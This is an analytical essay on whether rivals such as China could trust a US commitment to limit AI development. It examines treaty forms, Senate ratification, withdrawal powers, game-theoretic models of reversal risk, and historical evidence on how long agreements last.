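# Can Rivals Trust an American Promise to Limit AI? Senate Ratification, Withdrawal and Changes of Administration

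## The forms an American promise can take, and what an AI limit would require

An international limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement between governments to restrict how far or how fast the developers of the most capable AI systems may go. It would mean little without the United States and China, where the leading developers work. China's leaders would be giving up some AI development today in return for an American promise that later presidents would have to keep. The winner of the next US presidential election, in November 2028, takes office in January 2029, so any limit meant to last beyond that date depends on people who may have had no part in making it.

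Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one of them cannot assure the other that it will keep to it later. The problem can arise even when everyone is honest. An American president may sign in good faith and honour the limit until the last day in office, and China's leaders may believe this but still refuse, because the next president might resume development and gain a decisive lead before China could respond. American officials also have doubts about Chinese promises. The American side differs because an election can replace the government every four years, on a public timetable, and American law gives the new government several ways out. How easily it can leave depends partly on the legal form of the promise.

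### Five forms of promise

The Constitution describes one way to make an agreement with another country, and others have developed through practice. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for Congress, describes the main ones.

An Article II treaty is named after the article of the Constitution that lets the president make treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, provided that two-thirds of the senators present agree. The executive branch negotiates and signs the text, the Senate votes on whether to consent, and the president then ratifies the treaty, usually by exchanging formal documents with the other party. Newspapers often say mistakenly that the Senate ratifies treaties. A rival does not have a binding promise under such a treaty until the Senate has consented and the president has ratified it. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, such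 as a reservation that narrows what the United States owes, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them.

A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Congress can authorise a class of agreements in advance or approve a finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, as did the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements mainly where they settled financial claims against foreign governments, and it is unclear how far the power reaches when Congress objects.

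A political commitment is a promise that is not legally binding. The classic example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made pledges on borders and human rights. Recent American dealings with China on AI appear to be political commitments too. In September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, though it was not clear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but he mentioned no signed text (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits AI development.

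A president addresses an executive order to the federal government, not to another country. The order can carry out a foreign promise at home, and a foreign government may read it as a sign of policy, but the United States has no duty to other countries to keep it in force. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025.

| Form | Who must agree | Binding under international law? | Binding under American law? | Who can end it? |
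|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | President and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Yes, if self-executing; otherwise courts enforce only the statute that carries it out | In modern practice the president alone, though the Constitution is silent |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and majorities in both houses | Yes | Same rank as a federal statute, if self-executing | The president, unless the authorising statute restricts this; Congress can also direct an exit |
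| Sole executive agreement | President | Yes | Can prevail over state law; generally yields to federal statutes on matters that belong to Congress | The president |
| Political commitment | President or officials acting for the president | No | No | The president |
| Executive order | President | No | Binds federal agencies; reaches companies only through powers that the law already gives the president | Any later president; Congress can override most orders by statute |

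The law does not fully settle who can end a congressional-executive agreement. Congress can write the terms of exit into the statute, as it did in the 1948 law on joining the World Health Organization, which reserves a right to leave on one year's notice. In 2018 the Justice Department concluded that a president could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress, since no statute forbade it. Some scholars objected that the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. No court ruled on the question, because a new trade agreement replaced NAFTA first.

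### Three forms at home, one abroad

Kirgis (1997), in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, pointed out that the word "treaty" causes much confusion. In international law it covers any agreement that states intend to have legal effect between them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard statement of the rules, defines it as a written agreement between states under international law. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, observes that Article II treaties and executive agreements both meet that definition. If the United States broke a congressional-executive agreement on AI, China would have the same legal complaint as if the United States had broken an Article II treaty, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

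American law distinguishes treaties from executive agreements because of how it divides power between the president and Congress. In practice, presidents mostly avoid seeking the Senate's consent to a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) cites a study which found that well over 90 per cent of American international agreements since the late 1930s were executive agreements. No court has held that the forms are fully interchangeable or specified which subjects require a treaty.

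Arms control is one of the subjects where custom favours the Senate. When it consented to several arms treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments only as Article II treaties. Congress as a whole has been less strict. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2573, no action under an act of Congress may oblige the country to accept such a limit except through a treaty or further legislation. Whether these rules cover an AI limit would depend on what it restricts. A ban on certain autonomous weapons clearly limits armaments, but a cap on the size of commercial AI systems does so only if the systems themselves count as military assets. Senators who opposed the deal would have an incentive to argue that they do.

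The State Department's factors for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement include the risks to the nation as a whole, the need for later legislation, the intended duration, and the preference of Congress. On the first three, a far-reaching AI limit looks more like a treaty than a routine agreement.

Although Article II treaties and executive agreements have equal legal force, Nyarko found that the treaties lasted significantly longer. The study covered 7,966 agreements listed as in force between 1982 and 2012 and controlled for other differences between the two types. Nyarko argues that the Senate process is politically difficult, so a president who goes through it shows a stronger commitment. This is plausible, but such controls cannot rule out that presidents choose the treaty form for promises that would have lasted anyway.

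### What the president must report to Congress

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents had made agreements without its knowledge. The act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of executive agreements within 60 days of their entry into force. It did not cover any political commitments until Congress amended it in 2022.

The Secretary of State must now report every month to the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The report contains the texts of new agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments", with the legal authority for each. A nonbinding text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either committee writes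 to the Secretary about it. In April 2025 the Senate committee's ranking member used this second route to seek the text of the government's detention arrangements with El Salvador, and the Secretary later supplied it. The State Department must also publish many of the reported texts.

A written American commitment to China on AI would probably qualify for reporting. The department has already reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI. But the act exempts nonbinding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. It also requires officials to put binding oral agreements into writing, but has no such explicit rule for nonbinding ones. A spoken understanding between two presidents about military AI could go unreported for either reason.

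The reporting requirement also doesn't give Congress a vote. In 2022 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee described the amended act as "a basic notification and publication requirement" and no substitute for consultation. The reports do show a foreign government the legal basis of a promise. For every nonbinding instrument in the reports published through July 2026, the State Department relied solely on the president's constitutional authority. The next president will have the same authority and can use it to withdraw such a promise.

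### What an AI limit would restrict, and whom it must reach

A limit could apply to training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. It could also apply to the specialised chips that perform them, or to research into methods that make models more capable or cheaper to train. A draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, would restrict all three.

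Chips are the most familiar target, since they are physical goods and the American government already controls their sale abroad. AsiaOne reported that in November 2026 the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Those rules govern what reaches China, but a mutual limit would require control over what American companies do with their own chips at home.

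Private companies train the leading American models, and a promise between governments does not automatically bind those companies. American courts distinguish self-executing treaty provisions, which become enforceable domestic law on ratification, from non-self-executing ones, which bind the country under international law but which courts will not enforce until Congress passes a law. Mulligan notes that lower courts have treated provisions that spend public money or create crimes as non-self-executing. A serious AI limit would probably need money for inspectors and criminal penalties for companies that train models above the cap, so it would need implementing legislation from Congress. The House of Representatives, which does not vote on Article II treaties, would vote on that legislation.

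Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention through a 1998 act that made it a federal crime for private persons to use chemical weapons. Prosecutors later charged a woman under the act for spreading toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover her conduct, because judges presume that Congress does not mean to intrude on areas of traditional state authority. The decision left in place a 1920 ruling, *Missouri v. Holland*, that Congress may carry out a valid treaty even on matters otherwise reserved to the states. So Congress probably has the power to apply an AI treaty nationwide, but it would be wise to spell out which companies and computations the law covers.

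The statute brings a rival both risk and protection. If Congress never passes it, the United States is in breach from the start, since international law does not accept a missing domestic law as an excuse. A later Congress can also undo the limit. American courts apply a federal statute over an earlier treaty that conflicts with it, even though the country still owes the other party what it promised. But if a president withdraws from the agreement, the domestic limit stays in force until Congress acts, unless the statute was written to lapse on withdrawal. A hostile president could still enforce it weakly.

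### A pause or a permanent limit

A pause is a restriction that expires on a set date or lapses unless the parties renew it. A permanent limit has no end date. On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed one of each. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, had no end date and went to the Senate as an Article II treaty. The Interim Agreement limited offensive weapons for five years while the two sides negotiated a permanent deal, and Congress approved it by ordinary legislation.

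Under a pause, a government holds back AI development for a fixed period. A three-year pause that began in early 2027 would have to survive one presidential election. Companies could keep their staff and chips together in the meantime and plan for resuming work, which makes a pause easier to accept but also easier to break early. When the term ends, a government that has lost interest can let the pause expire.

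A permanent limit stays in force unless a government takes a visible step to leave, such as giving notice. However, it is far more demanding for the party that keeps it. Successive governments, including those whose voters never supported the deal, must keep forgoing the military and economic benefits of more capable AI, and companies must find another use for the people and machines they had set aside for the forbidden work. A party to a permanent limit may still be allowed to leave, since arms control treaties of unlimited duration commonly contain a withdrawal clause. An American pledge made in 2027 and still in force in 2050 would have lasted through six presidential elections, and the United States could probably have withdrawn lawfully at any point.

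## How changes of government weaken a promise

Game theory, the mathematical study of how decision-makers respond to one another, can be used to work out how much doubt about future elections a deal between rivals can bear. In the standard model, the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do well by cooperating, but each would do better by cheating while the other cooperates. Both have reason to cheat if they meet only once, but if they expect to meet again, a player who cheats now gives up the benefits of cooperating later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that this repeated version fits cases such as the defence budgets of military rivals better than the one-off game. An election that may end the deal makes the later benefits less certain, which weakens the reason to cooperate now.

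### A deal that each side reconsiders every four years

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit AI, and each government decides once per American presidential term whether to keep the limit. How well each government does in a term depends on both governments' choices.

| Payoff | This government | The other government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | Cheats | Keeps the limit | It gains a lead |
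| R (reward) | Keeps the limit | Keeps the limit | Both are safer |
| P (punishment) | Cheats | Cheats | The race resumes |
| S (sucker's payoff) | Keeps the limit | Cheats | It falls behind |

T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. The discount factor, d, measures how much a government values a payoff one term from now compared with the same payoff today. If d is 0.8, the government values a payoff next term at four-fifths of the same payoff today, a discount of between 5 and 6 per cent a year.

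Assume also that once either side has cheated or left, the deal is never revived and both get P in every later term. Game theorists call the strategy behind this assumption "grim" because a player who uses it never forgives. Let q be the reversal risk, the chance per term that a new American government ends the deal. For now, assume that such a government leaves openly, so China can resume development at the same moment and gets P rather than S.

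Since both sides get P after the deal collapses, it is enough to count what China gains above P. If China cheats now, it gains T − P once and nothing afterwards. If it keeps the deal, it gains R − P this term. It gains R − P again next term if the deal survives, which has a probability of 1 − q, and it discounts that gain by d. The next term is therefore worth d(1 − q)(R − P) today, the one after it d²(1 − q)²(R − P), and so on. The whole series adds up to:

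(R − P) / (1 − d(1 − q))

China does better by keeping the deal if this sum is at least T − P. Rearranging gives the condition:

d(1 − q) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right-hand side grows as cheating becomes more profitable. The left-hand side is the weight China gives to the next term, after allowing for its impatience and the American election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference whether such a factor stands for impatience or for the chance that the game will continue. If d is 0.8 and q is 0.25, the weight is 0.6, so China behaves like a much less patient government, with a d of 0.6, that has a reliable partner.

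### How much reversal risk a deal can bear

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s. With these values, the right-hand side of the condition is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If d = 0.8, China keeps the deal as long as 0.8(1 − q) is at least 0.5, so q can be at most 0.375. On these numbers, a deal could hold even if China expected a new American government to end it in as many as three terms out of eight.

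The result depends heavily on T. If a few years' lead in AI brought a lasting military advantage, the payoff from breakout would be larger, and T might be 9 instead of 5. The right-hand side then rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75, and the highest tolerable q falls to 0.0625, which is one reversal in 16 terms, or about one every 64 years. More patience raises this limit, but even a government that valued the future as much as the present (d = 1) would cheat if q were above 0.25.

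A new American government might also break the limit secretly. If China needed a full term to find out, it would get S for that term before both sides fell back to P. Keeping the deal is then worth:

((R − P) − dq(P − S)) / (1 − d(1 − q))

With T = 5 again and q = 0.25, cheating is worth T − P, or 4. If S = 0, keeping the deal is worth (2 − 0.2)/0.4, or 4.5, and the deal holds. If S = −5, keeping it is worth (2 − 1.2)/0.4, or 2, and the deal fails. The chance of a reversal is the same in both cases, so China's decision changes only because being cheated does more damage. The deal would just survive at S = −1.

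The same condition gives the highest reversal risk at which China would keep the deal in each case:

| | Open exit | Cheated for one term, S = 0 | Cheated for one term, S = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 37.5% | 30% | 15% |
| T = 9 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 3.6% |

Nobody can measure these payoffs for AI, so the percentages are useful only for comparison. They suggest that a rival's estimate of how much it could lose in four years matters at least as much as its opinion of American politics. Inspections and notice periods affect that estimate by giving the rival time to respond.

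The q in the table is also the rival's estimate, which may differ from the true risk. China might reason that half of American elections bring the other party to power, and that a new president from that party would end the deal half the time. That gives a q of 0.25, which is acceptable in only two of the six cases. American officials can do the same calculation using their own estimate of the chance that China reverses course.

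The model assumes that a deal never returns once it has collapsed, which is harsher than real politics. A later president could rejoin, which would give China more reason to comply. But if China could also expect to be forgiven for its own cheating, the threat that holds the deal together would be weaker.

### Why time is harder on a permanent limit

If q stays constant, China faces the same choice in every term, but the chance that the deal still exists shrinks with each one. The probability that it survives n terms is (1 − q)ⁿ.

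| Reversal risk per term (q) | One election | Six elections (2027 to 2050) | 25 elections (a century) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 94% | 68% | 20% |
| 25% | 75% | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 37.5% | 63% | 6% | Under 0.001% |

If the risk of reversal is 25 per cent per term, a three-year pause starting in early 2027 has a 75 per cent chance of lasting all three years, while a limit meant to last until 2050 has less than a 20 per cent chance of lasting that long. For a limit to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, the risk would have to be about 0.4 per cent per term, or roughly one reversal every 950 years.

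A permanent limit would have to last through more elections than a pause. A sudden exit by the other side after any of them would also do more damage, because companies would no longer have the staff and chips that a pause lets them keep together.

A constant q is a simplification. The risk might fall over time as companies and voters get used to the limit and fewer people have a stake in ending it. It might also rise, because cheaper chips and better training methods would make breakout easier for whichever side left first.

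A pause has a theoretical weakness if both sides know when it will end. In the last round, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so both will cheat. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction, but real people rarely follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people behave in long games of known length much as they do in games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. The argument also doesn't apply to two governments that expect to renew a pause, because they have no known last round.

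### How long American agreements have lasted

The history of American agreements is an obvious place to look for a value of q. Nyarko studied how long these agreements last using survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live after a treatment. Nyarko found that treaties outlast executive agreements, which bears on the choice of legal form. The data came from *Treaties in Force*, a list that the State Department publishes each year, and Nyarko treated an agreement as having ended when it dropped off the list. If an agreement was still listed in 2012, Nyarko counted it as having lasted at least that long, since its full lifespan was not yet known.

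Only 5 per cent of the agreements were Article II treaties. About a fifth of the whole sample had lapsed by 2012, after an average of 7.3 years. To compare the two types fairly, Nyarko used a Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(xβ)

Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement lapses at age t, and h₀(t) is a baseline risk that can rise or fall with age. The term x stands for the agreement's characteristics, including the president who signed it, its subject and the partner country, and β for how strongly each one raises or lowers the risk. Some versions also controlled for divided government and the president's share of Senate seats, while another used a score for how hard it was for the president to win Senate votes. Treaties had a lower risk of lapsing in every version.

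The gap in risk between treaties and executive agreements was slightly wider when the president making them had weak support in the Senate. The coefficients imply that a treaty then had about 27 per cent of the risk of a comparable executive agreement, against 31 per cent when support was strong. A wider gap would be expected if winning a harder vote showed a stronger commitment. But the difference is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary because presidents needed votes from both parties for a treaty throughout the period.

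In the working paper that preceded the published article, Nyarko estimated how likely a "typical" agreement made in 1982 was to lapse by 2012. The example, a defence agreement with Mexico under President Reagan, combines the most common features in the data. The paper gives the chance as 0.14 for a treaty and 0.4 for an executive agreement in one place, and as 0.15 and 0.5 in another. The lower pair is probably the better estimate, because the higher figures are probably cumulative hazards, which add up the risk from each year and overstate the probability when the risk is large. A cumulative hazard of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.39.

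The following projection uses both pairs. It is only an illustration and assumes that the yearly risk over those 30 years stays constant for a century.

| | Chance of lapsing in 30 years | Risk per year | Risk per four-year term | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 14–15% | 0.5% | 2% | 58–60% |
| Executive agreement | 40–50% | 1.7–2.3% | 7–9% | 10–18% |

If these figures were the reversal risks for an AI limit, a treaty would satisfy the model in all six cases above, and an executive agreement would do so only where T = 5. But the figures cannot be applied directly to an AI limit. Most agreements in the sample dealt with routine business that neither side had much reason to abandon, whereas an AI limit would tempt both governments every year. This difference biases the historical rate downward as an estimate of q. The rate may also be biased upward,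 because it counts agreements that ended without anyone breaking a promise.

Nyarko's published 2019 article presents the result as a comparison between treaties and congressional-executive agreements, but the State Department's list does not separate congressional-executive agreements from sole executive agreements. The working paper cites older estimates that sole agreements made up only 5 to 6 per cent of the total. Treaties still lasted longer when the paper left out the shortest-lived agreements, up to a tenth of the total, on the assumption that these were sole agreements.

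For AI, it matters more whether Congress approves the finished text or only authorises such agreements in advance. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”*, points out that agreements Congress approved after negotiation may last about as long as treaties, while those it authorised in advance tend to lapse sooner. If so, a vote by both houses on a finished AI deal might make it as durable as a two-thirds vote in the Senate would. The evidence is limited because Congress has approved so few agreements after negotiation.

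### Agreements that end on schedule

The most serious criticism of Nyarko's method comes from Koremenos (2019). *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* argues that the study omits the most important influence on how long an agreement lasts, which is how long the parties intended it to last. Some agreements are meant to be temporary, and one that expires on the planned date has served its purpose. Koremenos compares this to the treatment of a broken limb, which stops when the bone has healed.

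Many executive agreements in the data arranged sales of surplus American crops to poorer countries. The United States made four of these with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. In a survival analysis, each replacement would look like the end of a commitment, even though the two countries cooperated throughout.

Koremenos also checked the pattern in her own random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations treaty collection, 76 of which involved the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to cover matters with an unpredictable future, and far more likely to have a planned end. Negotiators may therefore choose the executive form because they expect to revise the deal. If so, the shorter life of executive agreements would be weak evidence about whether the United States keeps its word.

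Koremenos also argues that a fixed term can make a promise more credible. In the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas to steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room for the growth they expected. The countries probably could not have negotiated a permanent division. Because the agreement was temporary, each country could expect to do better by keeping it until it expired. Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983. The United States took part mainly to protect Latin American economies during the Cold War, and Koremenos thinks it would probably have refused a commitment with no end date.

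In the model, a government that signs a short agreement has to predict T and R only a few years ahead. This is attractive for AI, because neither side can know what a breakout would be worth in 2040. Negotiators therefore have a reason to consider renewable terms, despite the risk that a later government lets the deal expire.

Permanence can also be a sign that a promise is weak. Koremenos observes that the United States has ratified several human rights treaties of unlimited duration that are vague and require little change in its behaviour. She suggests that the temporary coffee agreements required more of it than the permanent convention against racial discrimination. Negotiators who could not agree on a strict permanent cap on AI might likewise settle for a permanent statement of principle. No later president would need to withdraw from it, because it would restrain very little.

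Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, raises a related problem with the State Department's list, which gives no reason for an agreement's disappearance. The United States may have withdrawn, the other party may have left, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, dropped off the list after it expired in December 2009. Only an American withdrawal reflects directly on American reliability. An agreement's presence on the list can also mislead, because a government can violate the agreement for years while it stays there. The list also includes what Swaine calls "zombie pacts", which no longer have any purpose.

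Nyarko anticipates part of this criticism. According to Swaine, he defends counting planned expiry by arguing that governments may choose an early end date partly because they doubt that a promise will last. Swaine accepts that this can happen but replies that nobody knows how often, or which side's reliability was in doubt. Nyarko's defense is weakest for agreements like the crop sales, where changing market conditions are enough to explain the short terms. The study gives good evidence that treaties stay in force longer, but much weaker evidence that later governments find them harder to abandon.

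Swaine also doubts that foreign governments care much about the treaty form. American senators insisted on a treaty in both cases that supporters of the signalling theory cite: the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, signed with the Soviet Union in 1979, and the 2002 treaty with Russia on strategic warheads. Moscow demanded in 2002 that the commitments be legally binding, which a congressional-executive agreement would also have achieved. The Philippines did want the US Senate to vote on an agreement about American bases, but such cases seem rare.

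A hard-won Senate vote may show a foreign government that the current president is serious, but the commitment problem is whether the next president will keep the promise. Treaty approval helps with this mainly because it has required votes from both parties, which suggests that at least some members of the opposition would defend the deal after their party takes power.

### Whether democracies keep agreements better

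If elections seriously damaged promises, democracies in general should be poor partners, since all of them hold elections. Much of the modern research suggests they are not. *Democratic states and commitment in international relations* (Gaubatz 1996) found that military alliances between democracies last longer. Gaubatz argues that democratic values and institutions make commitments easier to sustain, even when public opinion changes. The worry that democracies are unreliable is old, and *Wrecking Ball-In-Chief* (Janusch 2019) traces it to Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French observer of American democracy, and to the frequent turnover of leaders.

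Duration is a questionable measure here, as in Nyarko's study, because an alliance can last for decades without anyone having to honour it. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch therefore looked at whether allies intervened when war came. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), they argue that regular changes of government bring in leaders with different supporters to reward, and that organised interest groups can steer policy because most voters have little reason to follow it closely. Both could lead a democracy to abandon an informal commitment. On their account, democracies find formal alliances especially useful because their informal promises are less dependable.

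In *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) attribute much of democracies' apparent advantage in reliability to geography. Democracies cluster in regions that have long been peaceful, such as Western Europe, so their allies seldom call on them to fight. After accounting for this, Nieman and Gibler found that democracies were about as reliable as other states. Governments in more dangerous surroundings were more likely to break their commitments, and this danger predicted reliability better than whether a state was a democracy. They cite France, a democracy that abandoned its ally Czechoslovakia in 1938.

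This last finding seems the most relevant to an AI limit. The alliances that Gaubatz found to be durable were between democracies, whereas a deal with China would be between a democracy and an authoritarian rival in a tense setting. An alliance also commits a government to act in a crisis that may never come, while a limit would require it to give up something valuable every day. Democracies may also look reliable partly because they are careful about what they promise. Their alliances with each other more often require only consultation, which is easy to provide. A strict limit on AI would leave less room for such caution.

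Janusch argues that polarisation has weakened the main reasons researchers expected democracies to be reliable. A leader who needs broad support should have little reason to reverse popular policies, but American voters now divide sharply by party, even over basic facts. Legislatures can slow an exit only from agreements they have approved, and presidents increasingly rely on commitments they make alone. Voters were also expected to punish leaders who break national promises. Polls found that 59 per cent of Americans opposed leaving the Paris climate agreement and 28 per cent approved. For the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the figures were 63 and 29 per cent. President Trump nevertheless left both, with the support of most Republican voters.

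A Chinese official trying to estimate q would therefore learn little from a national poll showing that most Americans favoured an AI limit. Support among voters of the party out of power would be a better guide, since the next president to reconsider the deal would probably come from that party.

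## The two-thirds vote and the rejection of the test-ban treaty in 1999

An Article II treaty almost always needs votes from both parties, because neither has held two-thirds of the Senate's seats since the 1960s. Support from both parties can reassure a rival worried about the next election, but the two-thirds rule also lets just over a third of the Senate block a treaty. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The United States had stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and did not resume them after the vote.

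### From signature to ratification

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study prepared for the Senate, the process in Washington begins when the president or an official signs the treaty. In modern practice, a signature shows that the executive branch finds the terms satisfactory, but it does not commit the country to joining.

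*Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (Bradley, 2007) explains that a signature can still have some legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never joined the convention, but it has not denied that this rule binds it. Some lawyers think the rule forbids any breach of a treaty's core provisions. Bradley argues that it forbids only actions that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with or benefit from the treaty after ratification. A broader rule would let a president bind the country without the Senate.

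On Bradley's reading, a government that had signed a treaty capping AI models might break the rule by letting a company publish a model above the cap, because nobody could recall the copies. It is less clear whether ordinary training runs in the same period would break it.

After signing a treaty, the president sends it to the Senate, though no law requires this or sets a deadline. President Clinton's administration signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 and never sent it. The Senate refers a treaty to its Foreign Relations Committee, where it can wait indefinitely, because treaties do not lapse at the end of a Congress as bills do. The United States signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol against poison gas and ratified it 50 years later. Bradley cites a collection of more than 400 treaties that the country signed between 1776 and 1976 but did not ratify.

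The chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee largely decides whether a treaty gets a hearing. If the committee supports the treaty, its members draft a resolution of advice and consent, which can include reservations and other kinds of conditions. An amendment changes the treaty's text. An understanding records how the Senate interprets a passage, and some conditions require the president to act at home, such as by reporting on compliance. The Senate can add a condition by simple majority, but the other country must accept any change to the deal. In 1978 the Senate approved a Panama Canal treaty on the condition that the United States could use force to reopen the canal, and Panama's government nearly rejected the deal.

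On the floor, opponents can prolong the debate unless 60 senators vote to end it, so party leaders usually agree on a timetable in advance. The treaty then needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If it falls short, it normally returns to the committee, and a later Senate can take it up again. If it passes, the president can still decline to ratify it.

Every stage of making a treaty takes time, and a new president may take office before the process is finished. Clinton signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000, three weeks before leaving office. In May 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that it did not intend to ratify it. A rival that began to comply with an AI treaty on the day it was signed would risk the next president abandoning it in the same way.

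### The arithmetic of 67 votes

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes and 34 can block it. Every state has two senators, so the senators of the 17 least populous states could in theory block a treaty. At the 2020 census those states had 24.6 million people, or 7.4 per cent of the population. Their senators would be unlikely to vote together, since the states include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Idaho, so party numbers are a better guide to an actual vote.

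Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027, including two independents who sit with them, according to Hanson's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026). Republicans will hold the other 44. If every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would need 11 Republican votes, a quarter of the party's senators. Before the election it would have needed 20.

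Absences also matter, because the rule counts only senators who are present. Suppose all 56 Democrats vote yes, along with y Republicans, while a Republicans stay away and the rest vote no. The treaty passes if:

56 + y ≥ ⅔(100 − a), or 3y + 2a ≥ 32

With no absences, at least 11 Republicans must vote for the treaty. It would also pass with no Republican votes if 16 Republicans stayed away, or with six Republican votes and seven absences. An absence is worth two-thirds of a vote in favour. Senators who would accept a treaty but fear their own party's voters can therefore help it less visibly by staying away.

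With a Democratic majority, a Democrat will chair the Foreign Relations Committee and the majority leader will set the floor schedule. Republican leaders could therefore not block an AI treaty in committee, but they could still defeat it with 34 votes.

### What presidents gave for earlier votes

The Senate has approved arms-control treaties by large margins, but presidents have usually had to offer something in return.

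| Treaty | President | Time from signature to vote | Senate vote | What helped to win support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 10 weeks | 88–2 | Plans for new submarines and bombers |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | Under 6 months | 93–5 | A condition on how presidents may interpret the treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Clinton (Democrat) | Over 4 years | 74–26 | 28 conditions and a reorganisation of the State Department |
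| Test ban, 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 3 years | 48–51 | Safeguards on the nuclear stockpile, which failed to win enough votes |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | Over 8 months | 71–26 | More than $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex |

In 1972 the military chiefs supported limits on missile defences on the understanding that the government would keep modernising its offensive weapons. In 1988 senators were angry that the Reagan administration had reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to permit more testing of space-based defences. They attached a condition to the INF treaty that requires presidents to interpret it as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate consented. Such a condition could also protect a foreign partner, because it makes it harder for a later president to reinterpret away a treaty's limits while claiming to comply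 with it.

The chemical weapons vote required more bargaining. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, let the convention reach the floor after the administration agreed to merge the government's separate arms control agency into the State Department. Clinton also assured Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, in writing that he would be prepared to withdraw if other countries used the convention's trade provisions to spread chemical weapons technology. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans then voted for the convention. For New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, President Obama promised to fund warheads and laboratories and to continue with missile defence. Thirteen Republicans supported the treaty, and three did not vote.

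These bargains show a rival that a president is willing to make concessions for a treaty, but several of them funded more weapons or made withdrawal easier to justify. A large Senate vote did not guarantee that a treaty would last either, since later presidents left the Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties without asking the Senate.

Treaties have also become much less common. The Senate approved well over 100 in George W. Bush's eight years, many of them routine agreements on extradition and legal assistance that it passed in batches. It approved fewer in the next 16 years, under Obama, Trump and Biden combined. Presidents sent fewer to the Senate, and some of those they sent met objections to treaties in general. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people, modelled largely on existing American law, won a Senate vote of 61–38 but fell five votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

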